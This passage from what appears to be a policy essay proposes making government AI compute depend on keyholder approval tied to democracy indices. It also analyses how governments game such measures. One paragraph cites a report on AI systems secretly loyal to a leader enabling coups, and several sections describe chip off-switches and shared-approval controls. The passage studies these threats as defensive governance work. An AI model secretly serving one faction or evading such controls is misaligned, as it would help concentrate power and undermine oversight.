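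Nobody knows the true rates for V-Dem's rule, partly because people disagree about what counts as a power grab. Our World in Data reports that only about 32 percent of the episodes V-Dem identifies, in either direction, end in a change between democracy and autocracy. This figure understates the rule's accuracy, because many of these countries were becoming more democratic or were already autocracies. Of the 44 countries now becoming less democratic, 28 started as democracies, and 15 of those (54 percent) have become autocracies. This share probably overstates the rule's accuracy, because the list leaves out countries such as Poland and Brazil that have already recovered.

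A 27 percent chance of being right may justify an investigation, but it is a weak basis for cutting off a government's computers without further checks, especially if hospitals or tax offices depend on them.

### When the rule names an event

Since the 1980s, the US Congress has included a coup rule in its yearly spending laws. The rule stops most aid to a government after the military has deposed a "duly elected head of government" or played a decisive part in doing so. The restriction ends once the secretary of state certifies that an elected government has taken office.

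On 3 July 2013 Egypt's army removed Mohamed Morsi, who had won the presidency a year earlier. The United States was giving Egypt about $1.3 billion a year in military aid. Later that month the State Department said that the law did not oblige it to decide whether a coup had taken place, and that doing so would not be in the national interest. In October the administration held back some aircraft, tanks and missiles as a matter of policy, without invoking the coup rule.

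In Niger, members of the presidential guard detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, on 26 July 2023. The United States had about 1,000 troops there and a drone base it wanted to keep. It paused some aid in August but did not formally call the takeover a coup until 10 October, 76 days after it happened.

The facts were public within hours in both countries. Officials delayed or avoided the legal label because it would have forced them to cut aid. This discretion can be defended, because an immediate cut might have hindered American diplomats, who were trying to keep some influence over the new rulers and have Bazoum restored. But if officials can choose not to decide, the rule binds them only when they are willing to accept its consequences.

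The American rule would also miss most of the cases that a compute rule is meant to catch. It applies when soldiers depose an elected leader. The elected leader was the one seizing power when Yoon sent troops to parliament and when Tunisia's president shut parliament in 2021.

The African Union's rule is broader on paper. Its founding treaty bars governments that take power unconstitutionally from taking part in the Union's activities. Its 2007 charter on democracy lists what counts as unconstitutional, including coups, an incumbent's refusal to leave after losing a free election, and constitutional amendments that undermine the democratic transfer of power. The Union's Peace and Security Council decides on suspensions, and it acted within days or weeks after coups in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between 2020 and 2023.

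The African Union has also made exceptions. In November 2017 Zimbabwe's army put President Robert Mugabe under house arrest, and a general said on television that this was not a military takeover. Mugabe resigned a week later, as parliament began to impeach him, and the African Union did not suspend the country. In April 2021 Chad's president, Idriss Déby, died after being wounded near the front. A military council led by his son dissolved parliament and set aside the constitution. The African Union called for a transition to civilian rule but did not suspend Chad, an important military partner against armed groups in the region.

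The treatment of Guinea is more troubling for anyone concerned with elected governments. President Alpha Condé changed the constitution in 2020 and then won a third term, which the old constitution would have barred. The African Union did not suspend Guinea for this, although its charter gave it grounds to consider doing so. It did suspend Guinea in September 2021, when soldiers overthrew Condé. A coup is easier to recognise than this kind of change, because other governments can say that an amendment approved by referendum is constitutional.

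When the trigger is a named event, people therefore argue about what the word means instead of how large a score is. Drafters can make the rule harder to evade by describing observable events, such as troops preventing members from entering parliament, instead of using a label such as "coup". The rule also needs a deadline and a default. For example, keyholders could treat the event as having occurred if the person responsible has made no finding within 72 hours. That would have prevented the United States from leaving open whether a coup had occurred in Egypt, though officials could still have given the wrong answer.

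## How governments game the measures and put pressure on the assessors

American officials kept aid flowing to Egypt in 2013 by declining to say whether a coup had taken place. A government judged by a published score can't avoid a verdict that way, so it has a reason to try to influence the score. Gaming means trying to improve a measure without improving what it is meant to measure. A government can change its laws but not its practice, distort the data, improve only what outsiders notice, or find a friendlier assessor. It can also put pressure on the people who produce the score.

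### New rules, old practice

When only one firm bids for a public contract, officials may have arranged the lack of competition in advance. One of Hungary's 17 promises to the EU in 2022 was to bring the share of EU-funded tenders with a single bid below 15 percent by the end of the year. The only step due that autumn was an audit of the counting method. Hungary's own audit office for EU funds found the method adequate, with one exception. The Council of the European Union recorded the step as taken, so Hungary passed the first check before the year's result was known.

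The method mattered a great deal. In one set of figures from Hungary's procurement authority, reported in Daily News Hungary's *Huge changes in Hungarian public procurement*, the share of single-bid tenders depended on who was counting:

| Contracts | Hungarian count | EU method |
|---|---|---|
| Above the value at which EU tender rules apply | 21% | 31% |
| Below that value | 6% | 8% |

The EU method covers a narrower range of contracts. According to the OECD's *Improving Competitive Practices in Hungary's Public Procurement*, it leaves out failed tenders, some negotiated contracts and all framework agreements, in which a public body chooses its suppliers once and then buys from them repeatedly. Framework agreements are left out even though the Commission had criticised Hungary's use of them in April 2022.

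Suppose a ministry runs 100 tenders and 30 attract a single bid. If it moves 20 of those 30 purchases into a framework agreement, the single-bid share falls from 30 percent to 12.5 percent (10 of 80). The ministry has met the target without attracting any new bidders. We can't tell from the published shares whether Hungarian ministries did this.

The share for contracts under EU tender rules fell from over 41 percent in 2021 to about 27 percent in 2024, according to *Brussels's Criticism of Hungary's Public Procurement Unjustified* (2025), an article in Magyar Nemzet, a daily that supported Viktor Orbán's government. These figures include contracts without EU funding, so they do not directly test the 2022 pledge. But Hungary had made the same 15 percent promise for contracts it paid for itself, as the OECD noted. The Hungarian Public Procurement Authority changed its statistical method in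 the first half of 2024, according to its *Flash Report H1 of 2026* (2026), so figures from before and after the change may not be directly comparable.

A fall of about a third was probably at least partly real, and the OECD thought Hungary needed a more realistic target. The level of competition is better evidence of gaming. In 2022 the Council found no sign that Hungary's earlier changes to its procurement system had made the market more competitive. Contracts had become more concentrated, and firms linked to the ruling party had become more likely to win. An assessor should suspect that a reform has changed little in practice if the same firms keep winning under the new rules.

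The procurement authority later announced that every single-bid tender would trigger an investigation and that it would recommend declaring such tenders invalid. This gives officials a strong reason to find a second bidder, even if it is a friendly firm willing to lose. An assessor who counts bids should therefore also check who wins and whether the losing bidders ever win.

The recovery plan's official milestone for Hungary's Integrity Authority was "Start of activity", which a single meeting could satisfy. K-Monitor (2023), a Hungarian anti-corruption group, found that the authority had suspended one procurement procedure in its first eight months. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Assessment of Hungary's Compliance with Conditions to Access European Union Funds* (November 2025) lists the formal requirements and the deficiencies in practice for each milestone.

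### The end of the Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized firm. Governments competed to rise in the ranking, and the Bank used it in its own lending. In an outside review for the Bank, also titled *Doing Business*, Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues (2021) cited 681 projects, worth $15.5 billion, that used the ranking as a justification, a goal or a way to monitor results.

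In October 2017 the World Bank's Doing Business team finished its 2018 edition, in which China fell from 78th to 85th. The Bank was asking its member governments for more capital at the time, and Chinese officials had complained about their ranking for months. Staff then looked for a way to raise China's position, according to *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, a law firm's report to the Bank's board (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021).

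Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if the team added data from Hong Kong. This would have raised China to 70th, but the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled it out for political reasons. The team also considered using only the higher-scoring of China's two surveyed cities, Beijing and Shanghai, but that would have raised other countries too.

A small group then searched for answers that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change without affecting other countries' scores. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about its effect and no other country had the same law, so the team gave China more credit for it. This change and two others, to the data on starting a business and paying taxes, raised China's score by almost a point and returned it to 78th place.

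Two years later, staff changed the data for three more countries. Jordan was due to top the list of most improved countries. Simeon Djankov, who had helped found the ranking and was by then a director at the Bank, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. When a check found that Jordan's data were correct, the team raised Saudi Arabia above it. The team also made one of the same changes for the United Arab Emirates, which had a similar tax system. Djankov also had the team leave out three reforms by Azerbaijan.

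The Bank published corrections in December 2020. The table combines details from BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* and the Indian newspaper Udayavani.

| Edition | Country | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | 78th | 85th |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | 62nd, and most improved | 63rd, and not most improved |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | 16th | 16th, with a slightly lower score |
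| 2020 | Azerbaijan | 34th | 28th, and among the ten most improved |

China's false ranking had stood for more than three years. In an internal audit, nine of 15 staff members said managers had pressed them to manipulate data, and eight of the nine had complied. Machen and colleagues found that staff feared for their jobs and thought they had nobody to turn to. They did not report the problem to management until Djankov had left.

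Some of those involved dispute this account. Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund (IMF), strongly denied the findings, according to the South China Morning Post's *World Bank review finds 'pattern of government interference'*. The IMF's board kept her in office after its own review. Djankov said he had no role in revising the 2018 report. Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim had ordered any improper change and stressed that they were not accusing Chinese or other government officials of misconduct.

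The China case is worrying for anyone designing a trigger. On the investigators' account, the Chinese government complained to the World Bank, which wanted its support, and the Bank's own managers had the data changed, so the government did not need to falsify anything itself. The Bank also sold governments advice on how to improve their scores, which Alfaro and colleagues called an apparent conflict of interest.

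In Azerbaijan's case, by contrast, Djankov suspected the government of influencing the local professionals who supplied the data. The team's check confirmed most of the reforms, but he overruled it and still maintained that he was right. A manager who is convinced that a country is gaming a measure can therefore distort the measure too, especially when there is no written rule on what evidence is needed to discount a reform.

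The clearest sign of this kind of manipulation is a change to the data after someone has seen the result. The Bank's reviewers looked for changes made between the draft circulated internally and the published report, which they could do only because the earlier data still existed.

On 16 September 2021 the World Bank (2021) announced that it was discontinuing *Doing Business*, so even countries that had reformed honestly to climb the ranking lost it.

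### False growth and satellite images

A government can also distort figures before they reach an assessor. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official economic growth with the growth of night-time light seen from satellites. More economic activity generally means more light, and a statistics office can't easily fake it. In simplified form, his test is:

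ln(GDP) = *a* × ln(lights) + *b* × autocracy + *c* × autocracy × ln(lights) + country and year effects

A value of *c* above zero means that autocracies report more economic growth than democracies for the same growth in light. Using data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, gives the example of a government that reports 2.7 percent growth when the true rate is 2 percent.

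Martinez tested many differences that might explain why autocracies would produce less light for each dollar of output, including the structure of the economy and the level of development, and they did not explain the gap. The satellite data also have weaknesses. *Lost in Translation?* (2025), a critical review of this kind of research, points out that images from the older satellites are blurred and make bright city centres look no brighter than suburbs. But it also notes that these data work comparatively well for large areas, and Martinez compared whole countries. The estimate is an average, so nobody should use it to correct one government's figures.

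*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, an earlier version from April 2018, estimated a smaller overstatement of 15 to 30 percent in the most autocratic countries, but it has the most useful result for a rule-writer. Martinez looked at poor countries that qualified for World Bank grants and cheap loans, and found that the extra reported growth appeared only after a country's income had passed the limit for this aid. One would expect this if governments avoid exaggerating while it could cost them money. The MCC also has an income limit, so a government near it has a similar reason to look poor.

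Martinez also found the gap in investment and government spending, where the figures rely on the government's own information, but not in exports, imports or private consumption, which trading partners or household surveys can partly check. Assessors have good reason to be suspicious of strong growth that appears only in figures nobody outside the government can verify. Democratic governments overstate growth too. Chan, who also used night lights, found that in democracies, overstating growth by about 1 percent preceded a rise of about 0.5 percent in voters' support for the government.

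### Improving what outsiders notice

In *How Autocrats Weaponize Women's Rights* (2022), Elin Bjarnegård and Pär Zetterberg used the term "genderwashing" for autocrats' practice of taking credit for progress on gender equality and so drawing attention away from repression in other areas. In Rwanda, a prominent example, women have held more than 60 percent of the seats in the lower house since 2013, the highest share in the world, while President Paul Kagame won the 2024 election with 99 percent of the vote.

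Having more women in parliament seems to improve an undemocratic country's image among ordinary people abroad. In survey experiments in Sweden and the United States, Sarah Bush and Zetterberg (2021) described imaginary undemocratic countries to respondents. People rated a country as more democratic, and were more willing to support aid to it, when more of its legislators were women.

A published index rewarded Saudi Arabia's reforms to women's legal rights. In May 2018, weeks before the government let women drive, the authorities arrested several of the women who had campaigned for the change. Loujain al-Hathloul, one of the best-known campaigners, was still in prison in January 2020, when the World Bank's *Women, Business and the Law* named Saudi Arabia the most improved country. Its score had more than doubled to 70.6 out of 100.

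Many Saudi women benefited from the new rights. The index measured women's legal rights and recorded the change correctly, but that change was not evidence that the government had become more tolerant of opposition.

The Liberal Democracy Index has a version of this weakness because it averages different kinds of rights. V-Dem's index of equality before the law and individual liberty includes questions on women's property rights and freedom of movement. In the invented country of Ostavia, the overall score fell from 0.454 to 0.405 when the government weakened the courts. If the government then raised its score on that equality index from 0.75 to 0.90, the overall score would recover to 0.429. This would reverse about half the drop, although the courts would be no freer. The warning sign is components moving in opposite directions, with improvements in areas that do not threaten the ruler's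 hold on power. A drafter can look for this by setting separate limits for courts, elections and the media.

### Friendlier verdicts

Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) spent weeks in Azerbaijan for the October 2013 presidential election and judged the count bad or very bad in 58 percent of the polling stations where they watched it. Observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics led by Russia, approved of the election. Short visiting delegations from the European Parliament and the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly also approved, calling it free and fair around election day, so the government could cite them against the OSCE.

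Researchers call observers who reliably approve flawed elections "zombie monitors". *Zombies Ahead*, by Sarah Bush, Christina Cottiero and Lauren Prather, linked their spread to regional organisations with many authoritarian members. Such observers often make short visits, give their verdict quickly and publish little about their method. A drafter can't rely on an organisation's reputation alone. In 2018 independent investigators reported strong suspicions that some members of the Council of Europe's assembly had acted corruptly in Azerbaijan's favour.

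Governments can also try to produce their own ratings. In September 2020, while the EU was negotiating the conditionality regulation, the Hungarian and Polish foreign ministers announced a joint institute to examine the rule of law across the EU. Péter Szijjártó, the Hungarian minister, said its purpose was to stop others from taking the two countries for fools.

After V-Dem and Freedom House downgraded India in 2021, foreign minister Subrahmanyam Jaishankar called the raters "self-appointed custodians of the world". In 2022 Sanjeev Sanyal, a member of the prime minister's economic advisory council, and Aakanksha Arora, a deputy director on its staff, published a paper on three democracy indices. They objected that the scores rested on the opinions of a few unnamed experts, and that two of the indices put India at about the level of the 1970s Emergency, when the government jailed opponents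 and censored the press. They wanted Indian think tanks to produce rival world indices, and the government to press the World Bank over its use of such ratings in the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which affect countries' credit ratings. Al Jazeera reported in March 2024 that a large Indian think tank was preparing a democracy index at the government's request.

The objections deserve an answer, because secret panels are hard to question and the comparison with the Emergency is striking. But a government's interest in measuring democracy is suspicious if it begins only after its score has fallen. An honest rival assessor would publish its method before its results, and its findings would sometimes embarrass its sponsor. If a compute rule accepts the findings of any "recognised" assessor, a government can set up its own. The rule has to name its assessors or set conditions that a body friendly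 to the government would fail.

### Pressure on the people who assess

The contributors to *Doing Business* were mostly lawyers, accountants and other professionals who worked in the countries they scored. World Bank staff told Alfaro and colleagues that they believed officials in several countries had instructed contributors how to answer. None of these cases is public, so nobody knows how common the practice was. A contributor whose licence or clients depend on the government may also change an answer without being threatened.

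Governments can find watchdogs that work under their own names more easily than anonymous ones. Transparency International Hungary (2024) asked in its annual corruption report whether the EU's conditions had improved the rule of law. In June 2024 the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's government had created to examine foreign influence, opened an investigation into the organisation. In May 2024 Russian prosecutors declared Freedom House "undesirable", so people in Russia who work with it can be prosecuted.

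Governments can also use funding to put less visible pressure on assessors. Freedom House was getting most of its income from US government grants when the Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025, and it had to lay off staff and end programmes. In October the MCC stopped using its ratings. Freedom House still published its worldwide report in 2026, and its *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) continued to criticise the United States. For July to October, the tracker rated one area of American democracy stable, five "under pressure" and two of "serious concern".

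The freeze hit thousands of organisations, so it does not show that Washington was punishing Freedom House for its scores. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that also lost American money, notes in its *International Impact Report 2025* (2026) that foreign aid as a whole fell by almost a quarter in 2025. An assessor that depends on one government's funding can lose its staff if that funding is cut for any reason.

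*Silenced, Sidelined and Under Threat* (2026), a report by the president's political opponents, the Democrats on the Committee on House Administration, accuses the US administration of turning the tax authorities against nonprofits that disagree with it. The report also says that proposed federal rules would require nonprofits to align with the administration's priorities to receive grants. An assessor that took such a grant would find it hard to criticise the administration.

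International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm that publishes democracy ratings, faces pressure through its members, because governments that it scores also help to run and pay for it. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including International IDEA and the Venice Commission, whose legal opinions the EU's regulation names as a source. India took the chair of International IDEA for 2026, though this does not mean that India can change its own rating.

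V-Dem released its data on its usual schedule in March 2026. Being based at a Swedish public university protects it from American budget cuts, but would be a weaker safeguard if the government under assessment were Sweden's.

### Would expert scores survive higher stakes?

Expert-coded indices resist some of these methods better than official statistics do. A government can pass a law on university independence in a week, but an expert who has just seen that government dismiss a rector doesn't have to raise its score because of the law. For this reason, the Academic Freedom Index (2026), which uses V-Dem's methods and assessments from 2,357 scholars, measures freedom in practice. A ministry also can't submit false scores to V-Dem, because V-Dem's experts assign the scores themselves.

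Expert judgement does not solve the problem. *Doing Business* also relied on experts, often only one or two per country on a given subject, and its managers altered the results at headquarters. Alfaro and colleagues noted that the Bank had never released the underlying data or even the questionnaires. V-Dem publishes its experts' individual ratings without their names, so outsiders can rerun the model and would have a better chance of noticing an altered score.

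V-Dem's panels are small too. If a government placed two loyal experts on a panel of five, the model would probably give these outliers less weight, but if it placed three, the model might treat the two honest experts as unreliable. The government would have to do this on several panels to move the whole index much, and it would first have to find out whom V-Dem was recruiting.

Fear among experts is a more likely problem than infiltration. Most of V-Dem's experts are academics. According to the Academic Freedom Index, academic freedom fell substantially in 50 countries between 2015 and 2025 and rose in only nine. Its report singles out the fast and steep loss of university autonomy in the United States. Experts may drop out or soften their answers in the countries where a trigger most depends on them. Those who remain also have less information when a government controls the press and stops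 publishing court records.

Nobody has yet tied anything as valuable as a country's AI compute to a V-Dem score, so the scores' resistance to gaming at those stakes is untested. Even an honest expert may hesitate to give a lower rating if they believe it will shut down computers in their own country, while a committed opponent of the government may exaggerate to try to set off the trigger. Prestige and development loans were enough to corrupt *Doing Business*, so it would be optimistic to assume that V-Dem could keep working as it does now with compute at stake.

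### Checks and what they cost

An assessor could make indicators harder to game by publishing a pool of 40 and drawing ten at random after the year ends. A government that faked its results on ten of the 40 would expect only two or three of them to count, whereas it could fake every result on a fixed list of ten. The draw should take place in public, or the government will say that someone rigged it. Changing the indicators would make scores harder to compare across years and give governments that want to improve a less definite target. Keeping the whole list secret would be worse, since a government could not respond to criteria it had never seen.

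Assessors can compare the law with practice. Alfaro and colleagues recommended asking a representative sample of firms about their own experience, instead of asking a few experts how an imaginary firm would fare if it followed every rule. For courts, assessors could follow a sample of real cases and see whether officials obeyed the judgments. This takes time and money, and a hostile government can keep researchers out.

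To protect contributors, the same panel wanted compulsory anonymity, many more contributors and random selection from a pool of qualified people. It also proposed collecting no data in any country where the Bank could not guarantee anonymity. This last rule would protect individuals, but a government could then escape a score by making honest work too dangerous. A trigger therefore needs a rule for missing scores that does not count them as passes. Anonymity also makes it harder for the accused government to question the evidence.

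**The assessor should lock the data before anyone sees the ranking.** It should keep a dated copy, log every later change with a reason, and apply changes to the method only from the following year. *Doing Business* staff said they had a custom against changing the method midway through an edition, but nobody could produce a written rule. The drawback of locking is that an honest mistake in the method may have to stand for a year.

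The trigger should rely on several assessors with different funders, host countries and, above all, sources. The Worldwide Governance Indicators and International IDEA both use V-Dem data, so unfavourable ratings from all three may rest partly on the same experts. Requiring a majority of assessors to agree also lets a government block the trigger by winning over or disabling just enough of them to prevent that majority.

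An endowment lets an assessor publish an unwelcome score without depending on next year's grant. If the work costs $5 million a year and the fund can safely spend 4 percent of its capital annually, donors have to provide $125 million at the start. They also give up their easiest way to correct an assessor that becomes careless or biased, so the founding documents need to specify who can replace it and on what grounds.

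## Writing a refusal rule for the holders of AI compute keys

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that, as of April 2026, nobody had built even a prototype of a system that requires several independent parties to approve a large AI workload before it runs. A drafter can write a refusal rule for hardware that may exist in the 2030s, or settle for one based on the services cloud companies can already switch off.

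### Proposals for shared approval

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues suggested that several parties could hold digital "votes" and "vetoes" over the riskiest AI workloads. Their suggestion covered inference (running a finished model) as well as training. Inference matters because a government can track people with a model that somebody else trained. They also noted that approvers need to know what a job is for, although the details may be secret. One possible answer is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it.

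Later work has mostly concerned the lock itself. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* puts thousands of small circuits on each chip, and each circuit goes through these steps:

1. It generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to a stored allowance.
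4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the circuit stops the part of the chip that it controls.

Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that its owner has shielded and disconnected from the internet. The circuit only counts operations, so it can't distinguish reading X-rays from matching faces.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, proposed a more ambitious device, a second processor that monitors the AI chip and can prove facts about the chip's work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes such devices as conceptual. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, treat international trust in the devices as a prerequisite. A state would have to be confident that a rival had not built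 in a backdoor for controlling the state's chips.

Sastry and colleagues named regulators, independent auditors and an international body as possible approvers. Petrie named domestic regulators and countries that have signed an international agreement. Neither list includes a democracy index, so a drafter who wants to tie the keys to V-Dem's scores has no worked-out model to copy.

The political argument for shared control comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. The report argues that AI systems could replace many of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a power grab has always needed. It considers the danger greatest if the systems are loyal to one leader, openly or secretly, or if a small group has sole access to the strongest ones, and it recommends sharing access among several bodies.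 A keyholder who can refuse would restore some of the resistance that a reluctant colonel or clerk used to provide. But the keyholder would have to trust the description in a request for chips, whereas a clerk could read the order and often knew whom it concerned.

The table shows the current state of the technology. The entry on location is based on *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), and the others are based on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

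| Mechanism | State of development | What it could do for a refusal rule |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company closes an account | In everyday use | Stop work on that company's machines |
| A chip proves roughly where it is | Rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100 chip; Nvidia is developing its own version | Show that a government has moved chips |
| An off-switch inside the chip | Needs research and development | Stop work wherever the chip is |
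| Approval by several keyholders | Speculative | Prevent one person from approving alone |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that hardware locks would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chip companies had started at the beginning of 2027, the locks would be widespread some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Rahman points out that owners can't add them to existing chips unless the chips already have suitable firmware, so most of the chips that governments own today would stay outside the scheme.

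### What happened when companies refused

On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Fifty days later, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), Microsoft's president told staff that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. He said Microsoft had relied on its own business records and *The Guardian*'s reporting, without reading the customer's content. The newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access. Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel.

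By then the unit had apparently moved the data out of a Dutch data centre, within days of the report, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to *Guardian* reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon commented.

The other case led to a much harsher response. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supplied the US Department of War under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's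 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government was free to choose another supplier but had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October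 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

A compute rule would need three things that Anthropic lacked. The first is a way to monitor use and enforce limits technically. Anthropic's limits existed only in a contract, and it could not see how the department used Claude. The second is the participation of other suppliers, because the government could replace a single supplier like Anthropic the same day. The third is protection from punishment that is faster and more consistent than Anthropic got from the courts, which took more than five months to reach a first decision on the merits and then contradicted each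 other. Both companies acted on objections to particular uses rather than a judgement about the state of democracy in the customer's country. Such objections are easier to describe in a rule and to defend in public.

### Where the comparison with EU and MCC money breaks down

The EU and the MCC withhold money that is already in their possession. Hungary's police had no power to seize the €6.3 billion that the EU withheld. But a keyholder may live under the government whose orders the rule covers, where a judge can order them to sign and police can search their home.

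The chips may also be in that government's territory. Petrie designed the off-switch mainly to stop a well-funded group outside government, and considers a nation state that openly works on chips it holds a harder case. A refusal rule therefore has the best chance in a mid-sized country that rents much of its compute abroad. It would be weak against the United States, whose laws bind Nvidia and the largest cloud companies, or against China, which makes its own AI chips.

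A foreign government might press keyholders in its country to refuse over a trade dispute unrelated to democracy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that many states would reject remote shutdown because it gives geopolitical leverage to whoever controls it.

Refusing compute can also immediately harm people who depend on public services. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that unplugging a whole data centre would hurt other users if the centre also does important non-AI work, and recommends keeping AI and non-AI work separate. A refusal rule similarly needs a hospital's AI to be kept separate from an intelligence service's.

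### Which orders need approval, and what stays available

Suppose the client is Ostavia, the invented country from the earlier examples, with 10 million people and an elected government willing to sign such an agreement.

The rule could cover all government computing, only very large workloads, or only the agencies that can coerce people. If it covered everything, tax offices would depend on the keyholders. If it covered only very large workloads, it could miss surveillance, which may need few chips. Suppose each of the 10 million Ostavians makes ten minutes of phone calls a day, for a total of 100 million minutes, and one chip can transcribe speech 200 times as fast as people talk. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so each chip could transcribe 200 × 1,440 = 288,000 minutes of calls daily, and about 350 chips could transcribe every call in the country.

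The rule should cover every AI workload of the police, the intelligence services and the armed forces, whatever its size, including work that contractors do for them. Each request should name the agency, the purpose, the data and the legal basis. Keyholders have to sign the request unless its purpose is on a short list of forbidden purposes, such as tracking legislators, judges, candidates, journalists or protesters because of their political activity, or directing armed machines against people inside the country.

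The list also restrains the keyholders. Sastry and colleagues worried that vetoes can block desirable things as well as dangerous ones. If Ostavians elect a government that promised to deport more people, a keyholder abroad may find the policy cruel. But carrying it out is not in itself a power grab, so the rule should not let the keyholder stop it.

Hospitals, courts, parliament, the election office, benefit payments and the power grid should run on separate chips whose licences the keyholders may not withhold. Petrie suggests using different signing keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft, and this would also let hospital chips have their own key. Air defence and protection against cyberattacks need the same guarantee, because a foreign army might otherwise benefit from a refusal. Companies and private citizens would not need the keyholders' approval.

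The interior ministry could still try to run its surveillance on the hospitals' chips. If the public services have 10,000 chips and use 6,000, keyholders could license only 6,500, but the spare 500 would be enough to transcribe every call. Existing software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cloud settings where users cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. It also would not show whose calls a model is transcribing. The agreement must therefore give auditors access to the hospitals' usage logs and protect staff who report misuse. Microsoft's case suggests that staff reports may be the main source of information about misuse.

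### Who holds the keys, and what a falling score does

Ostavia needs some keyholders who know the country and some whom its government can't arrest. Suppose it has seven. The supreme court, the parliamentary opposition and the data protection authority each choose one from within Ostavia, and the other four are institutions, each in a different foreign country.

To choose the number of approvals, suppose that the government can force the three domestic keyholders to sign, and that each of the four abroad would wrongly approve an abusive order 20 percent of the time. Suppose also that a keyholder is available to sign a legitimate request 95 percent of the time. If the keyholders' decisions and absences are independent of one another, the chances are:

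| Approvals needed, out of 7 | Refusals that block | Abusive order goes through | Legitimate request gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 3 | 18% | 99.6% |
| 6 | 2 | 3% | 96% |
| 7 | 1 | 0.2% | 70% |

Requiring five approvals out of seven is reasonable in ordinary times, and six when there is reason to worry. Requiring six makes an abusive order much less likely to succeed, while a legitimate request still usually goes through. Requiring all seven would add little more protection and block nearly a third of legitimate requests. The real risks are higher than in the table if one government can pressure several keyholders at once. When six approvals are needed, two refusals block a request, so no foreign government should have influence over more than one keyholder.

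A falling score could make keyholders refuse outright, or it could only raise the number of approvals required from five to six. The smaller step is better because only 27 percent of alarms were real in the worked example of a fairly accurate rule, and because the EU's Court of Justice treats outside reports as evidence that needs checking.

The number of required signatures is awkward to change if it is fixed in the chip's circuits. One solution is to create eight keys and have the chips always require six signatures. Seven people hold one key each, and an automatic service abroad holds the eighth. The service normally signs everything, so five human signatures are enough. When a score crosses the threshold, the service stops signing and the government needs signatures from six of the seven people. The same requirement applies if someone destroys the service. If the government hijacks the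 service, the government gains only one signature.

The agreement should name V-Dem and Freedom House as assessors and let either trigger this stricter level. Requiring both would prevent more false alarms, but a false alarm would do little harm here and a miss could do a great deal. The stricter level should also apply if an assessor stops publishing a score for Ostavia, so that the government gains nothing by driving the experts away.

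The threshold should be a fall from the country's own past score, because a fixed level would flag many countries that have been undemocratic for decades. For V-Dem, a reasonable test is a fall of at least 0.10 on the Liberal Democracy Index, or at least 0.20 on any of its indices for courts, the legislature, elections or free expression. For Freedom House, it could be a fall of 10 points out of 100. Each test compares the country's current score with its highest since ten years before it signed, using the newest data for both years. Because the starting point is fixed, a government can't avoid the rule by declining slowly until the good years drop out of the calculation. But a long-standing dictatorship would never trigger the rule, so only countries that are democracies when they sign should be able to join.

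### Refusal, appeals and the return of access

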